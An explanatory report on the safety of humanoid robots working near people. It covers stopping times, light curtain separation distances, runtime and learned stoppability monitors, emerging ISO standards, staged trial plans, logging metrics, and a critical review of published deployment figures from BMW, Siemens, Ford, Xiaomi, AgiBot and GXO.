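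How quickly a robot can stop also depends on when in its stride the stop begins. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it generally has to finish the step and put the foot where it can catch its balance. Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because stopping too abruptly can tip the robot over. A site therefore needs the shortest stop that keeps the robot upright at the worst moment of its stride.

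Under the standard ISO 13849-1, engineers give a safety function a performance level from a to e, based on how often it would fail dangerously, that is, fail to work when needed. Level d allows fewer than one such failure per million hours, and level e fewer than one per ten million. Digit's onboard safety controller provides functions at level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That rating does not by itself give a failure rate for the software that keeps the robot upright.

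### The Siemens cell

Ding and colleagues at Siemens in Princeton studied how much of a humanoid's stop can be rated with existing methods. They had a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, carry a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor enclosed most of the workspace, which measured about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams that registers any interruption, guarded the open side.

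The team divided the stop into detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain and an emergency-stop button handle detection. A fail-safe industrial controller evaluates whether to demand a stop and sends the demand over a wireless link with built-in error checks. For the reaction, a program on the robot's onboard computer receives the message and commands the walking policy to bring the robot to a balanced halt. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer runs out and the robot halts anyway. After any stop, a person has to clear the area and reset the system before the robot can move again.

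For comparison, the team used a published Siemens design for an ordinary machine's emergency stop. Its reaction part is a pair of contactors, heavy switches that cut the power, which are checked against each other through the controller's monitoring. The whole design's calculated rate is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 136 million hours, which puts it at level e. In the humanoid cell, a wireless receiver, an ordinary Linux computer and the maker's balance policy replace the contactors, and nobody has established a failure rate for them. Existing methods can therefore rate the chain only up to where the command leaves the controller. The team did not calculate a rating even for that part of its own cell, and it claims none for the complete robot.

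The G1 also had an obstacle stop that used the robot's own laser scanner. Ding and colleagues left it out of the safety argument because they had not shown that it was reliable or independent of the rest of the robot. A supervisor could likewise sensibly welcome any extra protection without relying on it.

The time from an interrupted beam to a stationary robot breaks down as follows.

| Step | Source of the figure | Time |
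|---|---|---|
| The light curtain registers the interruption | Data sheet | 11 ms |
| The input module passes the signal on | Configured setting | 4–10 ms |
| The safety controller completes a program cycle | Measurement | 15–40 ms |
| The wireless message reaches the robot | Measurement; watchdog limit | 30–39 ms; at most 192 ms |
| The robot's computer handles the message | Measurement | 5–20 ms |
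| The robot comes to a halt | Measurement from video | 0.3–1.0 s |

With the measured wireless delay, the slowest values add up to 1.12 seconds, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1. If the wireless link takes all the time the watchdog allows, the total is 1.27 seconds. Either way, the robot's own halt takes most of the time, so a faster light curtain would hardly shorten the total.

The team then cut communication in four ways, three times each: it switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged the wired connection behind the access point, and stopped the safety controller. In all 12 trials the G1 reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The same fault used to make Digit fall, so the result is encouraging, although 12 trials cannot show that falls are rare. Ding and colleagues also do not break down the results by phase of the robot's stride,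 and 12 stops could easily miss the phase when a stop is most likely to cause a fall.

The test plan was much larger. It called for 20 to 30 trials of each kind of disturbance, including people breaking the light curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube or put it down, and emergency stops during walking and handling. The study reports the halt times in the table but no count of how those stops ended. It defers measuring the full curve of stopping distance against speed, the rate of false stops, the effect of repeated resets on availability, and the number of lost messages the link can tolerate before the watchdog halts the robot. For a site with people nearby, the stopping-distance curve is the most serious omission, because the required distance depends on it.

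### How far away the curtain has to be

ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safety devices, gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard:

$$S = K\,T + C$$

This is a simpler version of the calculation for speed and separation monitoring. $K$ is the same walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, $T$ is the total time from detection to standstill, and $C$ is again the allowance for reach. For a light curtain, $C$ in millimetres is $8(d-14)$, but never less than zero, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects objects as small as 30 millimetres adds 128 millimetres to the distance.

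If $T$ is 1.1 seconds, the distance is 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres, plus $C$. The watchdog limit raises it to 2.03 metres if the link starts to fail just as somebody walks in. The slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds, which would give 2.08 metres. The 1.3 seconds may include time the robot spent steadying itself, but a site would be unwise to choose a time shorter than one it has already observed.

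The simpler formula leaves out the robot's own movement, but a walking robot may be heading for the curtain when the person arrives. At 0.5 metres per second, it covers 0.55 metres in 1.1 seconds. Ding and colleagues add its braking distance to that, which is 0.25 metres if it brakes evenly over one second. The total is then 2.56 metres plus $C$.

This calculation is cautious because the 1.1 seconds include the braking. A robot that kept its speed for 0.1 seconds and then braked evenly would cover only 0.30 metres. But a robot that needs another step to recover its balance doesn't brake evenly, so the extra 0.25 metres is worth keeping until somebody has measured the stopping distances.

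The required distance is longer than the Siemens cell is wide. A site with little floor space can put the curtain further out, or have the robot turn round well before the open side and walk slowly near it. Ding and colleagues limit both the robot's route and its speed.

None of these distances allows for a fall. If Digit 5 toppled at full length, its head would land about 1.8 metres from its feet, and a bin in its grippers could land further away. The site should mark this fall zone separately and keep people out of it whenever the robot is standing under power, even if it isn't moving.

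### Monitors that run beside the policy

A light curtain reacts only to a person's arrival, so a separate runtime monitor checks whether the robot is walking too fast or leaning too far. In the simplest kind, the policy outputs a movement many times a second, and a small program compares a few readings, such as the robot's speed, its tilt and its distance from a line, with fixed limits. The movement goes ahead if every reading is within its limit; otherwise, the program replaces it with a slower movement or a stop. Engineers can test every branch of a program with a dozen rules, which they cannot do for a policy with millions of learned numbers.

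The rules can fail if their inputs are wrong, and those inputs often come from a learned detector. NVIDIA describes a warehouse design in which cameras on the building and AI software locate people. In this design, a rule-based program on a physically isolated part of the chip decides what the robot may do, and another component checks whether the camera images still resemble the detector's training images. If the lights dim or steam covers a lens, the robot falls back on its onboard safety functions.

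NVIDIA's example also shows that a monitor can remove protection. When the cameras detect nobody in a loading area, the program temporarily mutes an autonomous forklift's onboard safety system so that the forklift can work inside a trailer without constant stops. If the cameras miss a worker there, the onboard system that might have detected the worker is muted. A supervisor should find out whether a monitor can lift restrictions as well as impose them, and test it much more thoroughly if it can.

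#### Control barrier functions

A checker with fixed limits tends to act late and abruptly. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down gradually as it gets closer to a limit. It is a quantity $b(x)$, calculated from the robot's state $x$, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge. The controller accepts a movement $a$ only if

$$\dot b(x,a) \ge -\gamma\, b(x)$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The less room is left, the more slowly the robot may use it up.

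If $b$ is the distance to the yellow line and the robot walks straight towards the line at speed $v$, then $\dot b = -v$ and the condition becomes $v \le \gamma b$. The robot must therefore slow down as it approaches, and it never quite reaches the line. With $\gamma$ at 0.5 per second, it may walk at up to 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.5 when it is 1 metre away, and 0.1 when it is 20 centimetres away.

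At each step the monitor picks the permitted movement that is closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a - a_{\pi}\rVert^{2} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot b(x,a) \ge -\gamma\, b(x)$$

Here $a_\pi$ is the policy's proposal. If it already meets the condition, the monitor leaves it alone.

The mathematical guarantee holds only if the robot behaves like the model. The engineer has to know how each movement changes $b$, the sensors have to measure $b$ correctly, and the robot has to be able to carry out the permitted movement. A biped with one foot in the air may be unable to slow down as fast as the condition requires. If $b$ is the distance to a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, it shrinks even while the robot stands still, and the robot may have no movement that meets the condition. Barrier functions are therefore easier to rely on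 for keeping a robot within a line on the floor than for keeping it a set distance from a person.

#### Learning when a stop will work

A barrier function keeps the robot inside a safe region while it works. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, address a different problem: whether the robot would survive if someone pressed the button at this moment. They define the stoppability of a state $x$ as

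$$V(x) = \Pr\bigl(\text{the robot reaches a stable stance in time, with no fall or collision} \mid \text{the stop begins in } x\bigr)$$

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a robot with 29 joints, so the team trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded the states that a Unitree G1 passed through as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and put it down. They then restarted a simulator from many of those states, triggered the stop each time, and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the outcome. They trained the network on these labels, found the parts of the task where it made the worst mistakes, collected more examples there and retrained it.

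Targeted sampling improved the network's recognition of unsafe states, meaning those from which the stop would fail. With 7,339 simulated examples, the network recognised 87.9% of these states, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on about as many evenly spaced examples. For the physical G1, the team tested the network on five runs held back from training. It recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but only 70.0% of the safe ones, so at that setting it would raise a false alarm in 30% of the states from which the stop would work. The labels for the recorded states came from simulated stops, so these percentages measure agreement with the simulator more than success on a real floor.

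In the evenly sampled data from the physical robot's runs, about 35% of the simulated stops ended badly. In this task, that was usually because an arm hit something while the legs stayed still. The stop moves the robot into a standard pose, and its controller has no information about nearby objects. The risk was highest during picking and placing, when a co-worker is likely to have a hand close by, so a site that tests the stop only while the robot is walking will miss it.

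Engineers can trade missed dangers for false alarms by changing the alarm threshold. At the strictest setting that Sun and colleagues report, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe states in simulation but correctly classified only 62% of safe ones. At the loosest, it caught 81.5% of unsafe states and correctly classified 98.9% of safe ones. When the team raised the floor friction in the simulator, the network's detection rate for unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because the feet gripped instead of slipping slightly and the robot tripped over them. A new floor coating could therefore cause the monitor to miss more unsafe states, even with the same software.

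Sun and colleagues argue that an accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of safety integrity level 2, a grade in a related rating system. This is hard to accept because level 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours for a function that runs continuously, and a percentage of correctly classified states doesn't convert into an hourly rate. The percentage also leaves out faults in the computer and the sensors. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, more cautiously argue that the monitor can reduce the risk but cannot supply the evidence that certification needs.

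More data would improve the network's estimate, but the estimate would still be a probability. Each label records how one simulated stop ended, and training fits the network to the average outcome in states like those it was given. Training doesn't limit the error in a state nobody sampled, such as a robot with a worn ankle joint and a half-full bin. A barrier function can also be wrong, but an engineer can list its assumptions and check them one by one.

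Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, developed a newer monitor that handles cases where an upright stop looks unlikely to work. They trained a stopping policy for the G1 and two networks that estimate its chance of success. One network learned from the outcomes of simulated stops, and the other from physical signs of danger such as tilt, low height and continuing movement. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable over the last several readings. Otherwise its joints go into a damped mode and it sinks to the ground.

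The team started the stopping policy from 179,650 simulated poses taken from recordings of human movement, and it reached a stable stance from 96.4% of them. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds. The network's estimates ranked difficulty well. In a separate set of 590 simulated trials, the robot failed in 9 of the 510 that the network rated easiest and in all 30 that it rated hardest.

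Long and colleagues report that 99.78% of the stops approved by the two networks succeeded, and that the networks approved 3.89% of the stops that would have failed. If both rates refer to the same 179,650 episodes, the networks approved only about two thirds of the stops that would have worked. In the other third, the robot would have gone down when it could have stayed up. That may be reasonable in an empty cell, but beside a person a false alarm means an unnecessary fall. The supervisor has to know what the robot does when the alarm goes off before choosing a strict threshold.

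### What inspectors have examined and what the standard will cover

Outside inspectors have examined Digit, though under easier conditions than a shared aisle. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes a field inspection at an e-commerce fulfilment centre by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private laboratory that the US workplace safety agency OSHA accepts for such work. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates the inspection to November 2025. The inspectors evaluated mechanical hazards, electric shock and hazards from interaction with the robot. Agility says that passing allowed it to extend Digit's work from sorting walls to recycling plastic bins.

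The company also calls Digit "regulatory-approved", which is an overstatement because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve the robot. Agility notes that such evaluations are site-specific, and Digit was working behind barriers at the time. The inspection therefore provides good evidence about that installation, but very little about how the robot stops when someone steps out from behind a pallet. For Digit 5, Agility is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory examine the safety software before a separate body decides on certification. NVIDIA supplies the computer that runs the person detection, so the later, independent assessment should carry more weight.

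According to BSI, the British standards body, existing safety standards do not cover balancing robots in industry. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to industrial workplaces. ISO lists a draft standard for these robots, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), as under consultation in committee. TecnoAndroid reports that ISO's 89 voting member countries still have to vote on it after the committee's review. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. The drafters want to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel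 European version, on which work began in January 2026.

The draft applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It therefore excludes a humanoid on a broad wheeled base that stands safely when switched off. It also excludes a robot whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, even though it can fall on someone just as hard. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into particular applications, the part a site would need most, but until then each site has to devise its own tests.

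### Letting people in by stages

During a trial, teams are under constant pressure to let people in early, because someone has to free a stuck bin or adjust a gripper. In one example of what may follow, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure, whose robot works at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, alleges that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He sued Figure in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

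The complaint concerns the earlier Figure 02 robot. According to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, it alleges that impact tests produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull, and that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and left a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) adds that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and that, according to the complaint, the company had no formal system for tracking near misses. According to the technology blogger Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, the complaint also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called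 the claims "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court".

Whatever the court decides about these claims, a site can avoid that situation by setting out in advance what the robot must do before anyone comes closer. The numbers below are for an imaginary warehouse.

| Stage | What the site does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cell | Triggers at least 30 stops in each of these: walking, turning, carrying the heaviest load, reaching, and setting down. Uses the button, the person sensor and a cut in communication. | No fall, no contact with anything nearby, and no stop longer than the time used to calculate the separation distance |
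| Dummy | Moves a human-shaped dummy towards the robot at 1.6 m/s from every side, upright, crouching and half hidden by a pallet | A positive margin in every run, and no restart until a person resets the robot |
| Trained staff | Lets in two or three briefed volunteers, at half speed for the first week, while a colleague outside the fall zone holds a pendant | No breach, an explanation for every near miss, and a successful stop by every volunteer |
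| Ordinary shift | Opens the area to the usual staff, on one shift and in one aisle at first | No breach over an agreed number of encounters before the site adds another shift or aisle |

In the empty cell, the site should time some stops to begin while one of the robot's feet is in the air, since random timing may produce few such stops. It should also repeat the tests in the floor conditions expected during use, including dust, ramps and wet patches. A fall at this stage is useful because it shows how far the robot and its load reach. The engineers can then correct the fall zone before anyone stands nearby.

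Tests with a dummy can show whether the robot detects a person in time, which tests in an empty cell cannot. They matter most for a robot such as Digit 5, which is meant to rely on learned detection where the Siemens cell had a light curtain. A dummy in bright clothing with its arms at its sides is easy to detect, so the site should also dress it like the staff, have it carry a box in front of its chest, and bend it over a pallet. The site should also check that the robot's detector classifies the dummy as a person. If it doesn't, a successful stop may only show that the robot avoids large objects.

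Volunteers add movements that a dummy cannot, such as suddenly changing direction or reaching out to save a falling bin. They should do the real work while testers measure the remaining safety margins, and should not create emergencies to see what happens. False alarms also become a practical problem at this stage. If a monitor stops the robot thirty times an hour for no visible reason, somebody will eventually look for a way to switch the monitor off, so the site should set a limit on false stops and treat exceeding it as a failure.

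The supervisor should write down in advance which events send the trial back to an earlier stage. A fall should return it to the empty cell, even if nobody was near, because it means the stopping tests missed something. A missed detection should return it to the dummy. After an unexplained near miss, ordinary staff should at least stay out of the area until somebody has found the cause. If the supervisor sets these rules only after an event, production targets and the robot's recent good performance could influence the decision.

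## What to record, and what published trials report

A supervisor can send a trial back a stage after a near miss only if someone recorded it. Makers and site operators mostly log production, so judging whether the robot stays within its bounds requires separate counts of events such as near misses and interventions. The maker, site operator and supervisor need to agree on what each count includes before the first shift. Otherwise, they could each honestly report a different number of interventions for the same afternoon.

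### A working set of measures

The distances and times in this table are again those of an imaginary warehouse. Another site would choose its own.

| Measure | Definition | How to flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Time near people | Time in which the robot is moving and at least one person is within 3 m of it or its load | Have an engineer stand beside the robot during slow, easy work |
| Breaches per hour near people | Breaches divided by hours near people. A breach ends once the robot has been back within the bound for 5 seconds | Divide by all running hours, or treat a whole afternoon of breaches as one |
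| Margins | The smallest margin in each encounter with a person, for each bound separately | Report averages, or use the robot's own estimate of distance |
| Near misses | Events that came within an agreed amount of a breach, such as 20 cm, plus close calls that people report. Harmless breaches are near misses too, but they already have their own row | Choose the amount after looking at the data |
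| Interventions | Every act by which a person pauses, resets, corrects or takes over the robot, with its type and who started it. A pause and the restart after it count once | Count only some types, or log the rest as maintenance |
| Protective stops | Needed if somebody or something had entered the guarded area, needless if nothing had, missed if somebody entered and the robot carried on | Make the detector less sensitive, which removes needless stops and adds missed ones |
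| Remote assistance | Minutes from a remote operator's first command until the policy is back in control | Count only joystick driving and leave out the operator who clicks on the bin to pick up |
| Task success | Tasks finished correctly with no correction or takeover, divided by all tasks started | Count a remote correction as autonomy, or drop abandoned tasks from the total |
| Cycle time | Time from the start of a task to its correct completion, stops included. Report the median and the slowest 5%, and log waiting for work separately | Time only the undisturbed cycles |

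The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between robots. Suppose two robots each run for 100 hours. The first spends 2 of those hours near people and commits 4 breaches, while the second spends 50 hours near people and commits 20. The first robot's breach rate is one-fifth of the second's per running hour (0.04 against 0.2), but five times the second's per hour near people (2 against 0.4). Where a robot and a worker take turns at one place, the site should also report breaches per handover, since the danger there is a restart at the wrong moment.

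The number of interventions depends on the people as much as on the robot. If nobody dares to press the button, the count will be zero however the robot behaves. It also helps to record who intervened. A shift lead who pauses the robot to let a pallet through has probably seen nothing wrong with it, whereas a picker who hits the stop may well have. The record should also include help that workers give without touching the robot. For example, if a worker turns every carton so that its label faces the cameras, the robot fails less often, but no intervention is counted.

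Trials should record both needless and missed stops. Engineers who get 40 complaints a week about needless stops can raise the detector's threshold, and the complaints will fall. But the robot may then walk past people it used to stop for, and its log won't show this because it has no record of people the detector missed. The trial team therefore has to use a separate instrument, such as ceiling cameras, to count how often people enter the guarded area, and compare that count with the robot's log.

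Remote assistance looks smaller when measured by time than by tasks. Suppose a robot moves 60 bins in an hour, and a remote operator helps with 6 of them for 20 seconds each. The operator is in control for 2 minutes, so the maker can call the robot 97% autonomous by time, although one bin in ten needed a person. The site should record both figures, and log the start and end of every remote session on the same clock as the other logs.

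Success rates also depend on the unit counted. A robot that places each part correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes a three-part task about 97% of the time ($0.99^3$). Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, describes an unusually strict count by the robot maker Figure. When the company tested its robots on household chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, it counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and the robots succeeded in 56% of trials. A factory robot's published rate of 98% may be higher because the robot is much better at its job or because its maker counts smaller pieces of work.

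Finally, every entry needs the version of the software that was running, because training a robot for a job can now be quick. According to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026), 20 demonstrations are enough to train Hexagon's AEON robot to operate autonomously. A site could therefore change the robot's policy several times in a month, and a monthly breach rate would then combine results from several policies.

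### Figure 02 at BMW

The best-known trial with published totals took place in the body shop of BMW's Spartanburg plant. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment of the Figure 02 robot, which picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture for ordinary robot arms to weld. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. By the company's count, the robot handled over 90,000 parts in just over 1,250 hours of running time and helped to build over 30,000 X3 cars.

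Figure also set three targets: a complete cycle time of 84 seconds, including 37 for loading; all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift; and zero interventions per shift. The company gives no measured results for any of them. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) states that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these goals.

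Figure's definition of placement accuracy is good because a cycle with two parts right and one wrong counts as a failure. Its definition of an intervention is looser. Figure counts the times when a human "must pause or reset the robot". Read literally, this excludes a worker straightening a part by hand and a remote operator taking over for a few seconds. Because of the word "must", someone could also argue that a cautious worker's pause was unnecessary and doesn't count.

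The totals permit some arithmetic. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which matches one cycle per car. Spread over the runtime, that is

$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s}}{30{,}000} = 150\ \text{s per cycle}$$

The average of 150 seconds per cycle is nearly twice the 84-second target, but it does not show that the robot missed the target. The robot may have finished each cycle in 84 seconds and then waited 66 seconds for the next car. It may instead have taken 150 seconds every time, or worked fast and then stood still for long stretches while somebody repaired it. Figure doesn't define runtime, which might include practice, waiting and faults. The start and finish times of each cycle would show which of these happened, and the robot's computer presumably has them.

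At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about 25 working weeks. That is closer to the six months of daily runtime Figure mentions than to 11 months of full work. *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025) partly explains the difference. A BMW spokesperson told Del Rey that the robot only practised, outside production hours, until some time in March 2025, and that only one robot worked at a time. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had written about a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations".

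The robot completed 30,000 cycles in 125 shifts, or about 240 a shift. A success rate of just over 99% would mean about two failed cycles a shift, or about 250 over the whole deployment. A failure could be as harmless as a part placed a few millimetres off or as dangerous as a dropped sheet of sharp-edged metal. The percentage counts both the same way, so a supervisor needs a short description of each failure as well as the rate.

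Even less has been published about safety near people. BMW concluded that humanoids can safely perform precise, repetitive steps, but its release announcing this contains no count of stops, near misses or people nearby. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) lists "revised safety concepts with additional barriers and partitions" among the lessons of the pilot. BMW does not explain what prompted the extra barriers. The reason may have been a calculation of where the robot could fall, or somebody walking too close, and a log of near misses would show which. Such a log may not exist if Gruendel's disputed allegation about Figure's tracking of near misses is right.

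BMW announced the successor, Figure 03, in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The announcement again describes the first pilot as safe and gives no performance figures for the new robot.

### HMND 01 at Siemens and Ford

Reports of the trial at the Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen show how a figure for uptime can turn into one for autonomous operation. The robot, HMND 01, moved containers called totes from a stack to a conveyor, where human operators collected them. Its maker, Humanoid (2026), reports a two-week on-site deployment with 60 tote moves an hour, two sizes of tote and an uptime of more than eight hours. It claims continuous autonomous work for only "more than 30 minutes". Siemens repeats the eight-hour figure in its release but omits the 30 minutes, although a later company blog, Siemens' *Industry Signals* (2026), gives both. Min writes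 in a press account that the robot "operated autonomously for more than eight hours".

Uptime usually means the time a machine was available for work. A robot can be available for eight hours even if people have to free it every 40 minutes, so Humanoid's figures support only half an hour of unbroken autonomy. Its robot may have run longer without help, but Humanoid doesn't claim that it did.

Humanoid also reports success rates above 90%, both for all picks and placements and for autonomous ones. If the robot kept up 60 moves an hour for eight hours, it made 480 moves, and a 90% success rate allows up to 48 failures. If the hourly figure includes only successful moves, the robot made up to 533 attempts and failed up to 53 times. Nobody has published what these failures were. The same percentage would cover a tote that the robot gripped on the second try, which takes a few extra seconds, and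 one that slid off the conveyor towards an operator's feet, which is a near miss.

The 30 minutes of continuous work is also hard to reconcile with the 90% success rate. At this pace, the robot makes 30 moves in half an hour. If each move independently had a 90% chance of success, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%. So probably the robot's true rate was well above 90%, the company picked its best half hour, or "continuous" allows for failures from which the robot recovered without help. A production manager could reasonably count work with such recoveries as continuous, but a supervisor would still want them recorded, since a robot is most likely to surprise somebody when it lunges after a slipping tote.

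The Ford trial used the same model of robot at Ford's Innovation Centre in Cologne, which is not a production line. Humanoid (2026) reports that the robot carried totes with loads of eight kilograms between workstations for one uninterrupted hour, twice the target, and made 83 picks an hour where the partners had expected 50. It puts reliability in fully autonomous picking and placing at 97%, "given the particular conditions" of the trial, which at 83 picks an hour means two or three failures an hour. The robot also lifted a thin car body part with both arms and placed it on a table, but Humanoid publishes no figures for this task.

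The length of the Ford trial is unclear. In *Can humanoid AI robots really handle arduous factory work?*, Farrant calls it a six-week trial in "live factory-like conditions", but Humanoid's founder, Artem Sokolov, says in the same article that it took six weeks to get from discussion to a demonstration on site. If Sokolov is right, the robot may have spent only a small part of that time at Ford.

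### More recent figures

Makers published much larger numbers in 2026, though often with less detail. In March, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi published results for humanoids that fitted self-tapping nuts at its car factory in Beijing. Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* reports that two robots completed 90.2% of the work over three hours, on a line that produces a car every 76 seconds. The line would make about 142 cars in that time, so the robots left roughly 14 cars' worth of work undone. Somebody presumably finished it, perhaps by reaching in beside the robots, and a safety record should include such encounters. eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* notes that Xiaomi did not state how often operators stepped in or how the robots behaved when a part was out of line.

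By November, Xiaomi was showing a video of a full eight-hour shift of sorting console covers. According to Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026), the company had reached 98% on harder tasks in July, but it did not disclose the eight-hour shift's success rate, the number of parts, the need for human intervention or the power source. The video is labelled "Autonomous, 100x Speed", and at that speed a ten-second intervention would last a tenth of a second on screen. TechNode (2026) reported that Lei Jun, the chief executive, had said in March that the mean time between failures was improving. That could mean an increase from ten minutes to twenty or from ten hours to twenty.

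AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, has published some of the highest success rates, from a tablet factory run by Longcheer in Nanchang. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots working "24/7" from 23 to 28 June, which is 144 hours if all six days were full. The news site Lebanon24 reports what appears to be the same run as just over 64 hours, with more than 60,000 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%. That rate would mean about six failures, which is very good for handling tablets and doesn't depend on the number of hours. But a breach rate is calculated per hour, and the two accounts' hours differ by a factor of more than two.

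An earlier announcement about the same factory has a similar gap. IIoT World reports a throughput of 310 units an hour and a cycle of 19 to 20 seconds. One robot that handles one unit per cycle can process at most about 190 an hour, so the higher figure must cover several robots or several units per cycle.

A claim of no errors depends on what the company counts as an error. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports, on the maker's word, that PIABOT Robotics' G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without one. That may well be true, since the tasks took under 13 seconds each and were presumably simple. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* reports that Figure extended a livestream of its robots sorting packages from 8 hours to more than 24 after what Adcock called "zero failures". But in Humanoid.guide's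 *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an expert points to packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and to one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. Adcock apparently meant that the robots never stopped working. If a person were nearby, a package falling off the conveyor would deserve its own entry in the trial record.

Digit has one of the longest commercial records among legged robots. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) reports that total at a warehouse of the logistics company GXO in Flowery Branch, Georgia. The company presents the work as support for "safe human-robot teaming", but does not report its hours, interventions or stops. Digit moved these totes behind barriers, so the total is weak evidence of how the robot behaves near people, as are the company's 65,000 hours of operation.

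### The trials side by side

| Trial | Task | Barrier | Co-workers present | Adaptation | Bounds or breaches reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW Spartanburg | Loading sheet metal for welding | Welding fixture in a contained cell; BMW added barriers and partitions | Employees in the body shop; distance and time near the robot not published | Motions learned in a laboratory, then used on the line; later changes not published | None |
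| HMND 01, Siemens Erlangen | Moving totes from a stack to a conveyor | Not published | Operators collected the totes; time near the robot not published | Repeated changes with the help of a physical copy of the workplace; versions not published | None |
| HMND 01, Ford Cologne | Moving totes; lifting a car body part | Not published | Not published | One hour of data collected on the robot | None |
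| Digit, GXO Flowery Branch | Moving and stacking totes | Workcell | Outside the workcell | Skills trained from demonstrations, then refined in simulation; changes on site not published | None |

The last column leaves open whether these robots ever came too close to anyone. The companies wrote for customers and investors, who mostly want to know whether the machine can do the work. Without the time the robots spent near people, readers cannot calculate a breach rate for any of the four trials, and a site that wants to learn from them has to ask the companies for their logs. The Siemens trial deserves the most attention because people regularly came to the place where the robot set down its load. Humanoid also used its copy of the workplace for "rapid iteration throughout" the project, so the software may have changed between the first day on site and the last.

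### A sample record of one shift

The following record is invented. It covers a robot that moves grey bins from conveyor 2 to trolleys and is limited to 0.25 metres per second whenever a person is within 3 metres.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Shift | 06:00–14:00, aisle 4, ordinary staff |
| Software | Fingerprints match the accepted version at 06:00 and at 14:00 |
| Running time | 7 h, including 40 min waiting for bins; 1 h charging |
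| Time near people | 42 min, in 63 encounters |
| Breaches | 2, both of the speed limit: 0.31 m/s at 09:52 with the remote operator in control, 0.29 m/s at 12:17 with the policy in control |
| Smallest margins | Speed −0.06 m/s; separation 0.05 m; yellow line 0.40 m |
| Near misses without a breach | 3, all of separation: 0.17 m at 07:31, 0.12 m at 11:06, 0.05 m at 13:05 |
| Protective stops | 14: 5 needed, 8 needless, 1 unknown; none missed on video |
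| Interventions | 25: 14 resets after protective stops (shift lead), 2 pauses (pickers), 3 corrections by hand (shift lead), 6 takeovers (remote operator) |
| Remote assistance | 21 min |
| Tasks | 360 started: 342 finished unaided, 9 finished with help, 9 failed |
| Cycle time | Median 52 s; slowest 5% above 118 s |
| Gaps in the record | Ceiling cameras off from 10:04 to 10:16 |

A production manager could fairly report that the robot delivered 351 of 360 bins, or 97.5%. Excluding the nine deliveries that somebody helped with leaves 342, or 95%. If the site counted the six remote takeovers as autonomous and excluded only the three deliveries corrected by hand, it would report 96.7%. All three figures are accurate, so the contract has to specify which one to use.

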